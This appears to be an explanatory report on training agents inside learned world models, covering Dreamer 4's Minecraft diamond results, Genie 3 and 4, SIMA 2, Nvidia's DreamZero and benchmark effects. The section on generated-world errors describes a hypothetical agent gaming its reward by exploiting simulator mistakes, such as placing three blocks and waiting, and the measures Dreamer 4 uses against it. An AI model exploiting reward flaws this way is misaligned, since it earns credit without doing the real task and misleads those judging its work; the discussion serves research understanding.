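Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to find diamonds in Minecraft without letting it play the game during training. Finding a diamond involves gathering wood, mining stone and iron, and making progressively better tools. Experienced players need about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

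The training data was 2,541 hours of Minecraft played by paid contractors, with every action recorded. First, a world model with 2 billion parameters learned to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions. Hafner and colleagues then added small networks that imitated the contractors' actions and predicted when a player had completed a task, such as making a pickaxe. Finally, the agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model.

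Each practice run starts from a recorded scene. The agent chooses an action, the world model generates the next frame, and the reward network judges whether the agent has completed its task. Another network predicts how much reward the agent will collect from that point on, which gives a standard for judging each action:

$$A_t = R_t - v_t$$

Here $v_t$ is the predicted future reward at step $t$, and $R_t$ is a better estimate that uses what happened later in the imagined run. Training makes the action at step $t$ more likely if $A_t$ is positive, meaning the run went better than predicted, and less likely if it is negative.

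Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, and it found a diamond in 0.7 percent. No previous agent trained only on recordings had found one. An agent built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 and trained to imitate the same contractors made an iron pickaxe in 11 percent of games and found no diamonds. OpenAI's earlier VPT agent, trained on 270,000 hours of gameplay from YouTube, mostly got no further than making sticks.

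The agent did better with practice in the world model than with imitation alone, especially on the hardest items, so at least some of what it learned there applied to the real game. But the agent didn't work out the route to a diamond itself. The reward calculation multiplies future rewards by 0.997 for each step of delay, so a reward 1,000 steps away, or 50 seconds of play, counts for 5 percent of its value. A diamond 24,000 steps away counts for practically nothing. Hafner and colleagues instead gave the agent a fixed sequence of smaller tasks, much as Assran and colleagues gave their robot intermediate photographs.

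Even before any imagined practice, an agent that started from the world model imitated the contractors better than one that started from Gemma 3. Hafner and colleagues conclude that predicting video teaches a model things useful for making decisions. That is plausible, but their world model had trained on all 2,541 hours of Minecraft footage, while Gemma 3 was adapted using only the parts that showed relevant tasks.

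### How many recorded actions a world model needs

In a separate experiment, Hafner and colleagues trained world models on all the Minecraft video but supplied the actions for only part of it. They measured how accurately each model predicted the results of actions, on a scale where a model trained with no actions scores 0 and one trained with all of them scores 100.

| Hours of video with actions | Pixel accuracy | Structural similarity |
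|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 75 |
| 100 | 85 | 100 |
| 2,541 | 100 | 100 |

The 100 hours with recorded actions are 4 percent of the data. Assran and colleagues and Tong and colleagues also found that models could learn mostly from watching, with few recorded actions. But all of the diamond-hunting agent's training data included actions, so nobody has shown that 100 hours of them would be enough to train it.

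In another test, the model received video labelled with actions for Minecraft's ordinary landscape, but only unlabelled video for two other regions, which have different scenery and materials. On the same scale, it scored 76 for pixel accuracy and 80 for structural similarity in those two regions. When Hafner and colleagues left out the unlabelled video, the model generated those regions poorly. With that video, the model evidently learned what the regions were like, and it could apply controls learned in the ordinary landscape. This is encouraging for training on web video, though web video varies far more than three regions of one game.

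### Genie 3 and Genie 4

Dreamer 4 simulates a single game, while Google DeepMind's later Genie models generate a new world from a description. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) describes a model that runs at 24 frames per second in 720p resolution. Its worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and its visual memory goes back about a minute. Users can type in events, such as a change of weather, but an agent can't necessarily cause them itself. Hafner and colleagues note that an agent in Genie 3 can only move the camera and press one general "interact" button, which lets it walk around a kitchen but is too limited for cooking.

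Google DeepMind has tested its SIMA agents in these worlds. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent, built on the language model Gemini, that takes in video frames and outputs mouse and keyboard actions. It learned from people playing commercial games such as No Man's Sky and Goat Simulator 3, then by reinforcement learning. Although it had trained only in games and research simulators, it could navigate to places the researchers named in photorealistic worlds made by Genie 3. The researchers judged this by watching examples and did not measure a success rate.

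SIMA 2 can also practise without human players. One Gemini model generates a task, the agent attempts it, and another Gemini model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. The agent then trains on its own scored attempts. In ASKA, a survival game left out of its earlier training, the agent's scores on a fixed set of tasks rose above 50, the threshold for success. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also trained the agent this way in newly created Genie worlds.

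Google DeepMind announced Genie 4, the successor to Genie 3, on October 27, 2026 (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, *Genie 4*, 2026). It adds sound, more natural human movement and better physics. Sources disagree on how long its worlds last. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) gives up to two minutes, double the limit for Genie 3, while Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, lists around a minute of continuous interaction. Parker-Holder and Fruchter gave a few minutes for Genie 3, so Genie 4 may look better without running for longer.

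The product page lists training agents as a future application and describes the robotics work as early. In its robotics example, a Gemini language model writes a plan with several steps and passes them as captions to Genie 4, the world model, while Genie 4 generates video of what carrying out the plan might look like.

### Robots that predict video to choose their movements

A video model can also control a robot directly. Most general-purpose robot models start from a vision-language model, which learned from still images and text. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) argues that these models are better at identifying what to do than at doing it. One such model could move a drink can to a picture of Taylor Swift, because it had learned who she is from the web and how to move a can from robot data. It couldn't untie a shoelace unless the robot data included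 that skill.

Their alternative at Nvidia, DreamZero, starts from a video diffusion model with 14 billion parameters. Given a camera image and a written instruction, it generates the next stretch of video together with the movements that would produce it. Mathematically, this splits into two predictions:

$$p(\text{video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}) = p(\text{video} \mid \text{past}) \; p(\text{actions} \mid \text{video}, \text{past})$$

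The first factor predicts what the scene will look like if the task goes well, and the second infers how the robot's arm must have moved. A video model already does the first, so it needs robot data mainly to learn the second. DreamZero used about 500 hours of robot data.

On unfamiliar tasks and in unfamiliar places, DreamZero made more than twice as much average progress as the best robot models built on vision-language models. Progress can include partly finished tasks, and a robot that doubles a low score may still fail most of the time, so this result is stronger evidence for the value of video prediction than for the robot's reliability. Training on 12 minutes of video of people, or 20 minutes of video of another robot, improved DreamZero's performance on unseen tasks by over 42 percent in relative terms, even though the videos came with no recorded actions. It adapted to a new robot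 after training on 30 minutes of that robot's recorded movements.

These results weaken the objection that predicting pixels is too slow for controlling a robot. DreamZero generates one possible future at a time, whereas the planner using Cosmos compared hundreds. After a 38-fold speed-up, DreamZero does this about seven times per second. The results don't show that video alone is enough, because DreamZero also follows written instructions and its movements closely match the video it generates, including any mistakes. Ye, Ge and colleagues also found that larger video models led to better actions. *Action Images* (2026) argues that DreamZero still wastes much of its video knowledge by handling actions in separate modules. The paper's method instead draws the actions as images so that the video model can predict them directly.

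### When the generated world is wrong

An agent can only learn what its world model gets right. People playing inside Dreamer 4's simulation of Minecraft could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and rowing a boat, compared with five in the best earlier model. However, Dreamer 4's model retains only 9.6 seconds of context, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves, which matters because the game depends on collecting items. The physical world is even harder to model, given how poorly video generators do on tests of physical laws.

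Errors also build up, because the model generates each frame from frames it generated earlier. Suppose each frame has a 1 in 1,000 chance of introducing a lasting mistake. At 24 frames per second, a minute contains 1,440 frames, so the chance that a minute has no such mistake is $0.999^{1440}$, or 24 percent. Over 20 minutes, the time a good player needs to find a diamond, the chance is practically zero.

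Reinforcement learning can also teach an agent to exploit mistakes in the world model, because it reinforces any behaviour that earns reward. When a player placed a few blocks in Oasis, an earlier imitation of Minecraft, the model would fill in a large structure that nobody had built. An agent rewarded for building walls there could learn to place three blocks and wait, which would earn high reward in training but would not build a wall in the real game.

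Hafner and colleagues designed Dreamer 4 to limit these problems. They add a little noise to earlier frames, which makes the model less sensitive to its own small errors, and start each imagined run from a real scene. They also prevent the world model from using information about the agent's task. Otherwise, it might learn from the recordings that players told to find diamonds tend to find them, and generate diamonds for any agent with that task. A penalty also discourages the agent from straying too far from what the human players did. The agent's improvement in the real game suggests that these safeguards worked fairly well, but the penalty also makes the agent less likely to discover anything new.

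The most direct way to correct a world model's errors is to use real data. After each short stretch of movement, DreamZero replaces the frames it predicted with what the camera recorded, so its errors can't build up. That works when a robot is acting in the real world, but an agent practising inside a world model has no camera recordings to check against. Hafner and colleagues suggest adding small amounts of real experience to fix the model's mistakes. An earlier agent, Dreamer 3, learned entirely by playing the real game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every trained copy found diamonds without using human recordings. Dreamer 3 had simpler crafting controls than Dreamer 4, so the comparison isn't fair, but the result suggests that real interaction is very valuable where it is easy and safe.

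Another reply is that a practice world doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. SIMA 2 learned to navigate in games with very unrealistic physics and could still navigate in photorealistic scenes. I expect this to hold more for walking to a door than for untying a knot, where small errors about friction matter.

### Tests outside the physical domain

The SIMA Team tested Gemini on programming, mathematics and science before and after training it to act, to see whether the training had damaged its other abilities. The comparison is also a rough test of whether learning to act improves reasoning in words. The table shows each change as a percentage of the original model's score.

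| Test | After learning from recorded play | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0 | −8.4 |
| Mathematics (AIME) | −25.5 | −15.4 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3 | −19.5 |

All three scores fell. The team calls the losses minor, but a model that had scored 60 percent in mathematics would score about 45 after the first stage and 51 after the second. The scores fell even though the team mixed ordinary Gemini training data into the gameplay data to prevent this.

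The second stage is more relevant because the agent learns by trial and error in it. Mathematics recovered somewhat during that stage, but programming and science got worse, so the results show no consistent benefit. The experiment is a limited test of the wider proposal because the training took place in games and research simulators rather than generated worlds. There was also no comparison with a model given the same amount of some other training, and any narrow training might have caused similar losses. Dreamer 4 and DreamZero can't take such tests because they output actions and video, not answers in words.

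Parker-Holder and Fruchter call world models a key step towards artificial general intelligence because agents could train in an unlimited range of environments. Google's *Project Genie* adds that general intelligence requires systems that can handle the diversity of the real world. If general intelligence includes physical skill, practice in generated worlds could clearly contribute. Without training on actions, Gemini's smaller Flash-Lite model completed only 3.2 percent of the SIMA Team's game tasks and the stronger Pro model completed 7.0 percent, so training on text and images had not taught either model to act.

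Knowledge from language did help once the model had learned to act. In Minecraft, which the team had left out of the action training, SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while its predecessor, which wasn't built on a language model, completed tasks in two. The team attributes this partly to Gemini's prior knowledge of the game.
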